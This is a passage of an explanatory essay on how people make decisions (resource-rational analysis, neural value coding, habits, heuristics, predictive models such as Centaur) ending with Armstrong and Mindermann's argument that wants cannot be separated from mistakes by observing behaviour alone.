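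In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that models of decisions assume limited time, models of memory assume limited storage, and researchers can invent another limit for the next puzzle. They proposed using one limit everywhere, the amount of information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths replied that time and memory are different limits and should be measured separately, for instance by testing how fast someone can do a simple mental operation. Where that is impossible, they would judge a model by how well it predicts results it was not fitted to. This is a reasonable safeguard, but they admitted that limits are hard to measure and that their models can therefore be hard to refute in practice.

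Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus object that people often make disastrous mistakes that a little thought would prevent. People drive drunk, and parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord. Lieder and Griffiths answer that a procedure only has to do well on average over the situations a person meets, so it may fail badly in a few. That is fair, but it means no example of foolishness can count against the theory until someone specifies which situations the average covers.

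Another objection is that finding the best procedure can be much harder than finding the best action. Suppose a decision between two actions depends on ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible situations. In any one situation, the person compares only two actions. But a procedure assigns an action to every situation, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible procedures, a number with 309 digits. If we also judge a procedure by a property of the whole rule, such as how hard it is to remember, we can't find the best one by picking the best action for each situation separately.

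Lieder and Griffiths reply that people inherit, learn or copy their procedures, so they don't have to search for them. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have argued that evolution and learning face the same difficulty, because they also have limited time and can't search such a large space of procedures. Lieder and Griffiths largely accept that nobody should expect people's procedures to be perfectly resource-rational. They describe optimality as a way of generating hypotheses about the mind, not as a claim that people are rational. Using optimality this way protects the method from van Rooij's argument, but it also means the method's successes don't show that people optimise.

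The theory also takes the person's goal as given, since researchers have to specify $u$ before they can work out the best procedure. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes called for a principled way to choose $u$, and Lieder and Griffiths agreed that one is needed. The historians Henry Cowles and Jamie Kreiner gave an example of how easily an outsider can get the goal wrong. Between about 350 and 950, wealthy Christians in western Europe gave land and treasure to monasteries and churches. Some of their heirs considered the gifts a waste, but the donors expected to recover the investment in the afterlife. Someone who thought the donors were trying to preserve the family estate could not explain the gifts by their limited attention.

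Even if we have identified the right kind of goal, we may not know how strongly someone holds it. A commuter who chooses a road hastily may find planning exhausting or may not much mind being late. We cannot distinguish these explanations by watching, just as we cannot separate beta from the scale of the reward, so observing hasty choices does not settle whether they are mistakes.

Finally, a procedure may suit a past environment better than the present one. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that human memory is better at faces and places than at ten-digit numbers because our ancestors had no use for such numbers. That is plausible, but a researcher who can choose which past environment to assume has another way to make a failure look optimal. A related defence is that biases appear mainly in artificial experiments with little at stake. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task*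 examined this for anchoring, using a more natural task in virtual reality, and found that the bias persisted.

Researchers can measure an environment instead of guessing at it. John Anderson and Lael Schooler counted how often words recurred in newspaper headlines, among other sources, and found that a word was more likely to appear again if it had appeared often or recently. A memory that made the most useful items easiest to recall would therefore favour frequent and recent ones, as human memory does.

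### Predictions made in advance

If a resource-rational model is to do more than redescribe behaviour, researchers have to specify the goal, the mental operations, their costs and the environment before they look at that behaviour. The model should then predict how much people's thinking will change, not just in which direction, when a cost changes by a known amount. A cost estimated from someone's behaviour in one task should also help predict their behaviour in another.

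*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model in which people update their beliefs by drawing mental samples until they meet a stopping rule. In the model, someone who draws few samples tends to repeat their previous prediction in an ordinary learning task, but if an experimenter supplies a starting point, they stay too close to that instead. The model thus predicts two different errors from the same limit on sampling.

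Such predictions can also fail. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people who judge which way a cloud of dots is moving gather more evidence than would maximise their points per second. A researcher could explain this by assuming that people especially dislike being wrong, but would then have to show that the same dislike predicts their behaviour elsewhere.

In at least one case, researchers derived a new strategy first and found people using it afterwards. Participants chose between bets whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They knew the probability of each colour but had to click to reveal the payoffs. Lieder and colleagues had a computer search for the best way to choose, given that looking takes effort. When little was at stake and one colour was much more likely than the rest, the search found a shortcut that nobody had described before. The shortcut is to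 check what each bet pays for the most likely colour, one bet at a time, and take the first that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this shortcut on just the kind of problem where it is the best strategy. But as of Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 review, researchers had used such searches only on laboratory tasks with a simple, fully known structure.

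## How people decide: values, habits, rules of thumb and learned models

When several strategies work almost equally well, knowing the best one doesn't tell us which one people use. A café customer who orders coffee rather than tea every morning may be comparing how much they want each drink, repeating yesterday's order, or following a rule such as taking the cheaper drink unless the prices are close. Any of these could produce the same receipts, and a model trained on enough receipts might predict tomorrow's order without showing how the customer decides.

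We need evidence other than the usual orders to tell these accounts apart. Neuroscientists record the activity of brain cells while animals choose, and psychologists change what an option is worth or devise choices for which the accounts lead to different predictions.

### A common currency

If the customer compares values, their brain must put coffee and tea on the same scale, which neuroscientists call a common currency. The best-known evidence for such a scale comes from *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006), which recorded single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

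If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) describes three kinds of cell found in the recordings. "Offer value" cells respond to the value of one of the juices on offer, and "chosen juice" cells respond to which juice the monkey picks. "Chosen value" cells respond to the value of what it picks, whichever juice that is, so they should respond equally to one drop of grape and three of apple. None of these responses depended on where the juices appeared or which way the monkey had to move its eyes.

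Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found that orbitofrontal cells' responses to a juice stayed the same when the alternative changed. This would help to explain consistent choices, because if each option keeps its value whatever the alternative, preferences cannot run in a circle the way Karl's did when the travel agent exploited him.

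Recordings show only that the activity of these cells goes along with value. To test whether the region helps to make the choice, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, passed a very weak electric current through it in two monkeys. The monkeys saw the offers one after the other, so they could compare them only once the second had appeared. If we ignore any bias towards the first or second offer, the formula for the probability of choosing juice B is

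$$P(B)=\Phi\left(\eta\,\ln\frac{q_B}{\rho\,q_A}\right),$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the amounts on offer and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The exchange rate $\rho$ is how many drops of B are worth one of A, and $\eta$ sets how reliably the monkey picks the better offer, much as beta does in the Boltzmann formula.

For example, if $\rho$ and $\eta$ are both 3, a monkey will choose four drops of B over one drop of A 81% of the time, and two drops of B over one drop of A 11% of the time. If the current halved $\eta$, these figures would become 67% and 27%. The monkey would still treat three drops of B as equal to one of A, but would make more mistakes when offered more or fewer drops of B.

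Ballesta and colleagues found that applying the current during the second offer made the monkeys' choices more erratic but hardly moved the exchange rate. The same current during the first offer did not make their choices more erratic. The monkeys were no slower and did not abandon more trials, so they had probably not lost interest. In earlier experiments, stronger currents had biased the choices, which suggests that the region represents the values as well as helping to compare them.

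Experiments on rodents are less consistent. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats' choices between goods did not change. They had earlier got the same result with the outer part. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues severely disrupted mice's choices between juices by switching off the outer part. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) reports that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, to make economic choices.

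The region may matter only for some choices. Petracca notes that animals don't seem to need it when one reward is much larger than the other, or when long training has made the choice habitual. It is also unclear which part of the human brain corresponds to the one Padoa-Schioppa studied in monkeys.

### Choosing without values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can work out values but doubt that it usually does. Someone choosing between an orange and a car can pick the orange if they are thirsty, or the car if they have to get somewhere, without knowing what either is worth.

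They argue that the recordings have other explanations. A valuable option also attracts attention, causes excitement and makes an animal move more vigorously, so a cell that responds to any of these will seem to respond to value. Even a system that never calculates an overall value can produce signals that correlate with it. About twenty features of a site matter to a swarm of bees looking for a new home, but each scout checks only three or four, and not very accurately. Scouts that like a site recruit others, and the swarm chooses the site that gains supporters fastest. The scouts' signals correlate with the site's overall quality, though no bee has calculated it.

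In one early experiment, cells responded weakly to a juice when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like a preference than a value. The cells may instead be adjusting to the range of values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that offer value cells become less sensitive when the range is wider, but that the monkeys' preferences stay the same. Some other part of the circuit must therefore correct for the adjustment. This is compatible with a common currency, but it means we cannot read a juice's value from a cell's activity without knowing what else has been on offer.

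The cells' activity might also just reflect which option is present. Most experiments use only a few options, so some cells that identify options will happen to respond most to the best one and least to the worst. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the cells represent value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice shown together should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. When they wrote, they knew of nobody who had tried this.

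Their best behavioural evidence comes from an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options was more likely to win a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a penalty. They then chose between the worse option from the reward pair and the better option from the penalty pair. They tended to pick the one from the penalty pair, although the other was clearly worth more. This makes sense if they had learned which option to pick in each pair rather than what each option was worth.

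Some methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, learn in this way. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A program that directly adjusts its tendency to take each action may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets three drops, but we can't tell from its tendencies that the second action is better than the first. Likewise, the café customer may have learned to order coffee without storing any value for tea.

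Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that such a program still needs values in order to learn. If $\pi_\theta$ is a policy defined by the numbers $\theta$, and $J$ is its expected total reward, then the direction in which to change $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s,a)\right].$$

This means making each action more likely in proportion to its Q-value, the reward that follows from it in the long run. The program needs an estimate of the Q-value, but it can compute one from what happened and then discard it. In many laboratory tasks, each choice brings a single reward and has no further consequences, so the reward equals the Q-value on average. This makes it easy to overlook that the program is estimating values.

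So the customer may not consult a value when ordering, but something in their brain must still register how well the coffee turned out. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that researchers who doubt that the brain represents value should question the objective, which is usually to maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Both kinds of learning method assume that objective.

### Where rewards come from

A video game awards points, but a coffee gives the brain only sensations, such as taste and warmth, and the brain has to decide whether they are good. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox. Their answer adapts an old theory of hunger and thirst, in which an animal has a set point, or desired level, for each of its needs and finds an outcome rewarding if it brings the animal closer to those set points.

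Suppose the customer is 4 units more tired and 3 units thirstier than they would like. We can measure how far they are from both set points as we would measure a straight line on a map:

$$D=\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5.$$

If a coffee reduces tiredness by 2 units, $D$ falls to 3.61, so the coffee has a reward of 1.39. If a tea reduces thirst by 2 units, $D$ falls to 4.12, a reward of 0.88. The customer therefore orders coffee. After the customer drinks it, another coffee would have a reward of 0.61 and a tea 1.37, so the next order is tea.

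The customer is optimising in both of these orders, since each time they choose the drink that most reduces $D$. An observer who gave each drink a fixed value would wrongly conclude that one order was a mistake, because they left tiredness and thirst out of the state.

Experiments seldom reveal this, because a monkey working for juice is thirsty throughout and the experimenter stops when it has had enough. When an animal has a single need that is far from satisfied, the reduction in its distance from the set point is just the amount of juice. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also have set points for things like financial security and moral worth. This is more speculative, because we can measure how dehydrated someone is but not how far they are from feeling morally worthy.

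### Habits

Suppose the customer has already drunk two coffees at a meeting and doesn't want a third. They will switch to tea if they order with the result in mind, but will probably ask for coffee anyway if they order from habit.

Psychologists call this a devaluation test, and developed it with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by following it with a drug that causes nausea, and gives the rat the lever again. Pressing now produces no food, so the rat cannot learn from the result that pressing leads to something unpleasant. If it presses less, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with its new dislike of the food. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson showed that rats can do this. Adams also found that rats with much more practice kept pressing.

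*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the usual interpretation of such results. A planning system learns what leads to what, and can respond at once when a goal loses its appeal. A habit system only makes rewarded actions more likely to be repeated. According to the article, habits take much less computation than planning but adjust only through new experience.

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to create habits in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create them through extra training had failed. Many researchers instead use the two-step task, a game in which the player chooses one of two spaceships and looks for treasure where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes flies to the other ship's planet. Suppose the red ship unexpectedly goes to the blue ship's planet and the player finds treasure there. A planner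 will take the blue ship next time, because it usually goes to that planet, but a player who repeats whatever brought a reward will take the red ship again. Most people's choices look like a mixture of the two.

That mixture may be misleading. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* shows that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the game can look partly habitual, and reports that players often have such ideas. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people with greater working memory capacity, who could hold more in mind at once, scored as less habitual (a correlation of −0.41). So a high habit score may partly reflect difficulty keeping track of the game.

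Planning and habit may also work together. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) argue that a habit is a sequence of actions that a goal-directed process selects as a whole. After deciding to visit the café, the customer might join the queue, ask for coffee and pay without further thought. Asking for coffee would then fail a devaluation test even though it was part of a plan.

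In all these accounts, rewards build habits, but Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found that people's slower learning may not depend on rewards at all. Collins reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people. In most of them, participants saw between two and six pictures, one at a time, and had to learn which of three keys went with each. They could easily remember the answers for two pictures, but with six they had to rely more on slower learning.

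In the standard model of slow learning, each key has a strength for each picture. After every press, the pressed key's strength for that picture moves part of the way towards 1 if the press was correct, or towards 0 if it was wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, a wrong press lowers a strength of 0.4 to 0.36. In Collins's habit process, even a wrong press moves the strength towards 1, so 0.4 rises to 0.46, or to slightly less if people learn more slowly from errors.

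People's mistakes show which explanation is right. Each picture had two wrong keys, and people who learn from their errors should avoid the one they have already pressed more often. People did this when there were few pictures. When there were six, their earlier errors made no difference to which wrong key they pressed in four of the five datasets that included that many. Late in learning, people in two datasets even favoured the wrong key they had pressed more often. None of the standard models that Collins tried could reproduce this pattern.

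The habit process strengthens right and wrong presses alike, so it could not learn the task alone. But working memory leads people to press the right key more often, so the habit process strengthens that key most. In simulations of choices between two options, the combined result looks much like ordinary learning from rewards, so experiments with only two options would often fail to distinguish this combination from reward learning.

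The result may not apply to every kind of learning. In six of the datasets, the right key never changed and the feedback was always true. Collins found the same pattern when feedback was sometimes false, but only 34 people did that version. A model with all three processes fitted less well but could also reproduce the errors. When researchers test people later, after working memory has faded, the standard model fits their choices better.

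### Rules of thumb

A customer who isn't relying on habit may still avoid weighing everything up. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that people often use simple rules that ignore most of the available information. Gigerenzer, Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig proposed one for gambles in 2006, called the priority heuristic. For two gambles in which nobody can lose money, it works as follows:

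1. Compare the smallest amounts each gamble can pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting those minimum amounts. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

We can apply the rule to two choices that Kahneman and Tversky used to show that people violate the independence axiom. The first is between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The minimum amounts, 3,000 and 0, differ by more than 400, so the rule stops at the first step and selects the certain 3,000. The second is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Both minimums are 0, and the chances of getting nothing, 75% and 80%, are too close to decide between the options, so the rule goes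 on to the third step and selects the chance of 4,000. In both cases, most people chose the option that the rule selects.

Prospect theory explains these answers with curved values and weighted probabilities, but the heuristic never multiplies a prize by its probability. According to Hayden and Niv, the heuristic reproduces several other patterns in risky choice, including some circular preferences.

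The priority heuristic fails badly on some easy choices. It predicts that people will choose a certain £10 over a 99% chance of £100, because the minimum payoffs differ by a tenth of the top prize, which is the rule's threshold for choosing the option with the higher minimum. Gigerenzer and colleagues intended it for difficult choices, in which the gambles have similar average payoffs. That limit is reasonable, but it means people must have some way of noticing that the averages are similar before they use a rule that never calculates them.

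Researchers can also record which figures people look at. Eric Johnson and colleagues reported in 2008 that people often looked back and forth between a prize and its probability, as they would if they were combining the two. But Hayden and Niv cite experiments in which people compared options one feature at a time, for example by checking every rent before any floor area. People may switch methods depending on what they are choosing and how the experimenter lays out the information.

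People also describe using such rules in more serious decisions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studied choices about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. In earlier interviews, some people had said they considered only whether a patient had any dependants, not how many. Others just counted the features that favoured each patient.

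Suppose one patient has three dependants and has waited six years, while the other has one dependant, has waited five years and is younger. Counting the features that favour each patient puts the first ahead by two to one. If we consider whether each patient has dependants but not how many, they tie on that feature and the count is one each.

Cousins and colleagues built a model that first learns how a person simplifies each feature and then combines the results. It predicted choices at least as accurately as other methods. When two models predict equally well, accuracy cannot show which process people use, so the evidence for these simplifying rules depends partly on what people say about their own thinking, which Friedman would not have counted as a test.

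### Models learned from choices

Researchers can train a flexible model on people's choices and see how much it can predict, instead of guessing a process and testing it. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) did this with about 13,000 pairs of gambles. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the team's neural network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The network rediscovered the curve that prospect theory uses to value gains and losses, but it also showed that the value people put on a prize depends on context in ways that no theory had described.

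In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study learning. In their game, 862 people repeatedly chose one of four keys, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points. The number of points each key gave changed gradually, so people had to keep learning. The researchers started with the best model they could write by hand, which keeps a running value for each key and allows for a tendency to repeat or switch. They then replaced parts of it with small neural networks and tested each version on people it had not been trained on.

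| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Best hand-written model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with learned formulas | 60.8% |
| Also uses what it has learned about the other keys | 65.4% |
| Also keeps a detailed memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Recurrent neural network with no imposed structure | 68.3% |

A recurrent network carries information forward from one choice to the next. The hand-written model achieves about four fifths of this network's improvement over guessing, so the classical theory is still useful. Letting a computer search for better formulas for updating values hardly helped. The theory's main fault was assuming that people remember only a running value for each key.

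*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write theories as short computer programs. The model repeatedly edited the programs, and the system favoured those that best predicted the choices of people, monkeys, rats or flies. A second stage simplified the programs. Across five datasets, the best programs predicted about as well as recurrent networks, though slightly worse for people. Of 58 programs, 54 predicted significantly better than the hand-written models.

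One discovery concerned people choosing among four keys. In the standard model, a key's value is an average of its recent rewards, so a high reward two turns ago should make people more likely to stay with it. In the new programs, each reward replaces the old value of the chosen key, while the values of the other keys drift towards the average of recent rewards. If a key gives 80 and then 40, its value is 40, the same as if it had given 20 and then 40. But the other keys have higher values after the 80 than after the 20, so the person should be more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data and found that people behaved this way.

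The most ambitious learned model is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). It is a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained further on written records of 160 psychological experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than the models psychologists had designed for that experiment. On a suitable average, it gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models and 56% for the language model before the extra training.

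Centaur also did well on some new experiments. In one with three options, it gave the option people chose an average probability of 66%, compared with 38% for a model designed for a similar experiment. But that model was easy to beat, since random guessing would give 33%.

### Whether prediction explains anything

Centaur soon attracted critics. The news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* describes tests by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. In one, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people can usually recall about seven. Bowers argues that a model can match human behaviour without working like a mind, just as an analogue and a digital clock can show the same time.

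*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method could fit data that had nothing to do with human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that comparing only outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. Musslick (2025) accepts that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, just as the AlphaFold program predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But a simulator must reproduce known effects and work in new experiments, and Musslick thinks Centaur does not yet do so reliably.

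Another worry is that Centaur may hardly use the task, since people often repeat themselves and a model could predict much of what they do from their earlier choices alone. Oh and Gobet tested this by training 14 smaller models on the same records and hiding parts of the text. When they hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. So these models do use the information in the experiment, though not necessarily as people do.

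Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. This suggests these models may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict from the records. If a theory predicts less well than such a model, psychologists know it leaves something unexplained. Even a simple theory has little room to improve its predictions once it does as well as the model.

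The limit holds only for the kinds of experiment in the training data, and we cannot assume that a model trained this way is close to it on a new kind. On familiar experiments, all 14 models beat the best language model that lacked the extra training, but on 18 new experiments only three did. The models also differed much more on the new experiments, where the larger ones did clearly better.

Prediction alone does not explain why the customer orders coffee, but it can help us find an explanation if we can change the model and see how its predictions change. Eckstein and colleagues learned that memory mattered by adding it to their model, which improved the predictions when better formulas had not. Kasenberg and colleagues got a rule simple enough to test in another way. Centaur has billions of parameters and predicts well, but researchers still have to find an explanation for the behaviour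 it predicts.

### Why there is no agreed theory

Researchers usually test each account on tasks that suit it. The monkeys in the juice experiments had two clear offers and no need to search for others. The priority heuristic needs stated prizes and probabilities. Collins's participants had to learn fixed answers, a task that could draw on both memory and habit. Petracca points out that even choosing wine in a restaurant can differ from such tasks, because a diner may want to pick up the bottles, read the labels or ask for a taste. The diner does these things to find out what the options are worth.

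Suppose the café customer visits a new café with twelve unfamiliar drinks. To apply the value account, we need to know how people value drinks they have never tasted. For the habit account, we need to know whether a cortado is similar enough to a coffee to trigger the old order. For a rule of thumb, we need to know which feature the customer checks first. A network trained on receipts from the old café has no data on most of these drinks. Each account needs an extra assumption, and the evidence from the tasks used to test that account doesn't supply it.

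A combined account, in which people plan when planning is worth the effort, follow habits in familiar places and use simple rules when they are rushed, is plausible. But to predict what the customer will do, we would have to know in advance how much effort planning takes and what counts as familiar. Deciding afterwards that the customer must have been acting from habit describes the order without predicting it.

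Researchers disagree about the basic process even within a single kind of task. Kasenberg and colleagues call learning from rewards one of the oldest questions in psychology and say it remains unsolved.

There is some evidence that a person's choices in different tasks are related. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) introduced a dataset in which the same people did several decision-making tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in others. Using these other choices improved the predictions, even for people who were not in the training data and for tasks of quite different kinds. In the supermarket study, by contrast, customers' consistency in an experiment was unrelated to their consistency when shopping. Better predictions alone do not show whether people carry over a stable set of values, a habit of repeating themselves or a favourite rule.

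## Whether wants can be separated from mistakes

Suppose we had unlimited computing power and a perfect version of a model like Centaur, which gave us a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether we could then find a reasonable description of roughly what the person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem because it removes the practical difficulties of collecting data and computing with it, but he thought it was still wide open.

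With the table, we could build a machine that acts exactly as the person does, including forgetting the same appointments. To do better than the person, the machine would have to depart from the table in some places, but the table doesn't mark which actions are mistakes. We would therefore need a model of the person's errors to determine which behaviour the machine should drop. Christiano doubted that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

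We also can't choose a model of error in the usual way, by how well it predicts, because every model that matches the table predicts perfectly. Christiano accepted that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. They probably aren't good enough for designing a city or running a company, where people make many kinds of mistake and we would most like a machine to do better.

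### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy $\pi$. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume the observer already knows $\pi$ completely, so watching the person for longer cannot help choose between compatible pairs.

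Their first result is that every reward function $R$ is part of some compatible pair, because we can choose a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$.

Take someone who always accepts cake. At least three pairs fit.

| Interpretation | Reward for taking cake | Reward for refusing | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes cake | 1 | 0 | Chooses the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, hates cake | −1 | 0 | Chooses the lowest reward |
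| Automaton, wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are |

A helper who believed the first interpretation would bring more cake, and one who believed the second would hide it. Under the third interpretation, it wouldn't matter what the helper did.

Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities even when we know the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". For example, ignoring discounting, adding a bonus for entering a room and an equal penalty for leaving it gives someone no more reason to pass through. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers can resolve ambiguities of this kind by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. When we don't know the planner, however, we can't rule out that the cake eater hates cake, no matter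 how many parties we watch them at.

Mistaking one interpretation for another can be costly. The regret of a policy is how much less reward it brings than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for a similar problem. If $\pi$ is now the policy of a helper who knows nothing about the person's reward function, then

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi,R)\ \ge\ \frac12\max_{\pi',R}\text{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

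Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Comparing a reward function with its negative shows why. Suppose a person values cake at 1, fruit at 0 and cheese at −1, or has exactly the opposite values. A helper who serves cake has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Serving cheese reverses these, and serving fruit gives a regret of 1 in both. For each dessert, the two regrets add up to 2, the gap between the best dessert and the worst, so at least one is 1 or more. This bound applies to the worst case, and a helper with some idea of what people like would expect to do much better.

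### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The theory that someone who eats cake hates it and reliably does the opposite of what they want seems needlessly complicated, so we might expect the preference for simplicity to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, which is called Kolmogorov complexity and written $K$. Suppose we have a program for any compatible pair. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", gives a program for the policy, so the policy cannot be much more complex than the simplest pair. From the policy, another short instruction gives each of the pairs in the table. For the first, it is "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else".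 Therefore

$$K(\text{each pair in the table})\le K(\text{simplest compatible pair})+c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the added instructions. This works for any policy, however complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate, and they are always among the simplest.

An even closer rival to the correct pair puts a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. Preferring simpler programs therefore barely helps to distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

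The theorem depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the added instructions are short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This gap in the theorem doesn't help an observer much, because they would already have to know the correct pair to design a language that favours it.

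The constant $c$ matters more than it seems to. In the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a theory 100 bits longer is about $10^{30}$ times less likely. If the correct pair were the simplest, we might therefore still have good reason to prefer it to the degenerate ones. Physics has similar degenerate theories. We could replace the laws of nature and the starting state of the universe with a single "law" that reproduces all of history from no starting state. This takes only a slightly longer program, yet physicists don't worry about it.

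Simplicity misleads us badly only if the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they present this as a conjecture. A correct pair must specify how much of each action is a mistake, which we cannot determine from the policy. For example, they ask why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements about such things also vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answers to questions about gambles are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

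*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes someone bidding for chocolate who prefers either milk or dark, and who may also have a bias that makes them bid more for the kind they like less. There are four combinations of preference and bias but only two patterns of bidding, so the bids supply one of the two bits needed to describe the bidder fully, and the other must come from extra information.

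The conjecture seems likely to be true, but nobody has proved it. The shortest description of a person's behaviour probably describes a brain and its surroundings, without a planner or reward function, and separating it into those two parts would take extra information. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing an informal version of the theorem by Armstrong, says that the theorem's proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly extend to the methods that machine learning researchers use to keep their models simple, though Shah thinks it suggests that those would fail too.

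### The assumptions people share

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. The philosophers' principle of charity is one, since an interpreter who follows it assumes what counts as sensible before seeing any evidence.

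In *Anchoring vs Taste*, Armstrong shows how such an assumption can work. In one case, someone values a bar of chocolate at £1 or £3 depending on an irrelevant film they have just watched. In the other, their valuation depends on whether the chocolate contains nuts. The behaviour has the same form in both cases, yet most of us would call the first a bias and the second a preference.

Armstrong imagines that one part of the person's mind describes the decision to another part, which sets the price. The description includes the fact about the nuts but not the fact about the film, which affects the price by another route. If we assume that only facts in the description can reflect preferences, the film causes a bias and the nuts are probably a matter of taste, as *Anchoring vs Taste* concludes.

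We could also design an agent that includes the film in its description of the decision. By the same rule, this agent prefers to pay more for chocolate after certain films. *Humans interpreting humans* grants that such an agent looks ridiculous, but only if we think of it as human. It behaves exactly like the first agent, so nothing in its behaviour is ridiculous.

People disagree about whether some choices show a bias or a preference. *Three anchorings* describes a clear bias, a clear preference, and a debatable case between them, in which the chocolates differ in something to do with attitude. If a customer pays more because the shopkeeper is charming, we could call it a bias or a fondness for charming shopkeepers. A machine with our shared assumptions would be no better than we are at deciding which it is.

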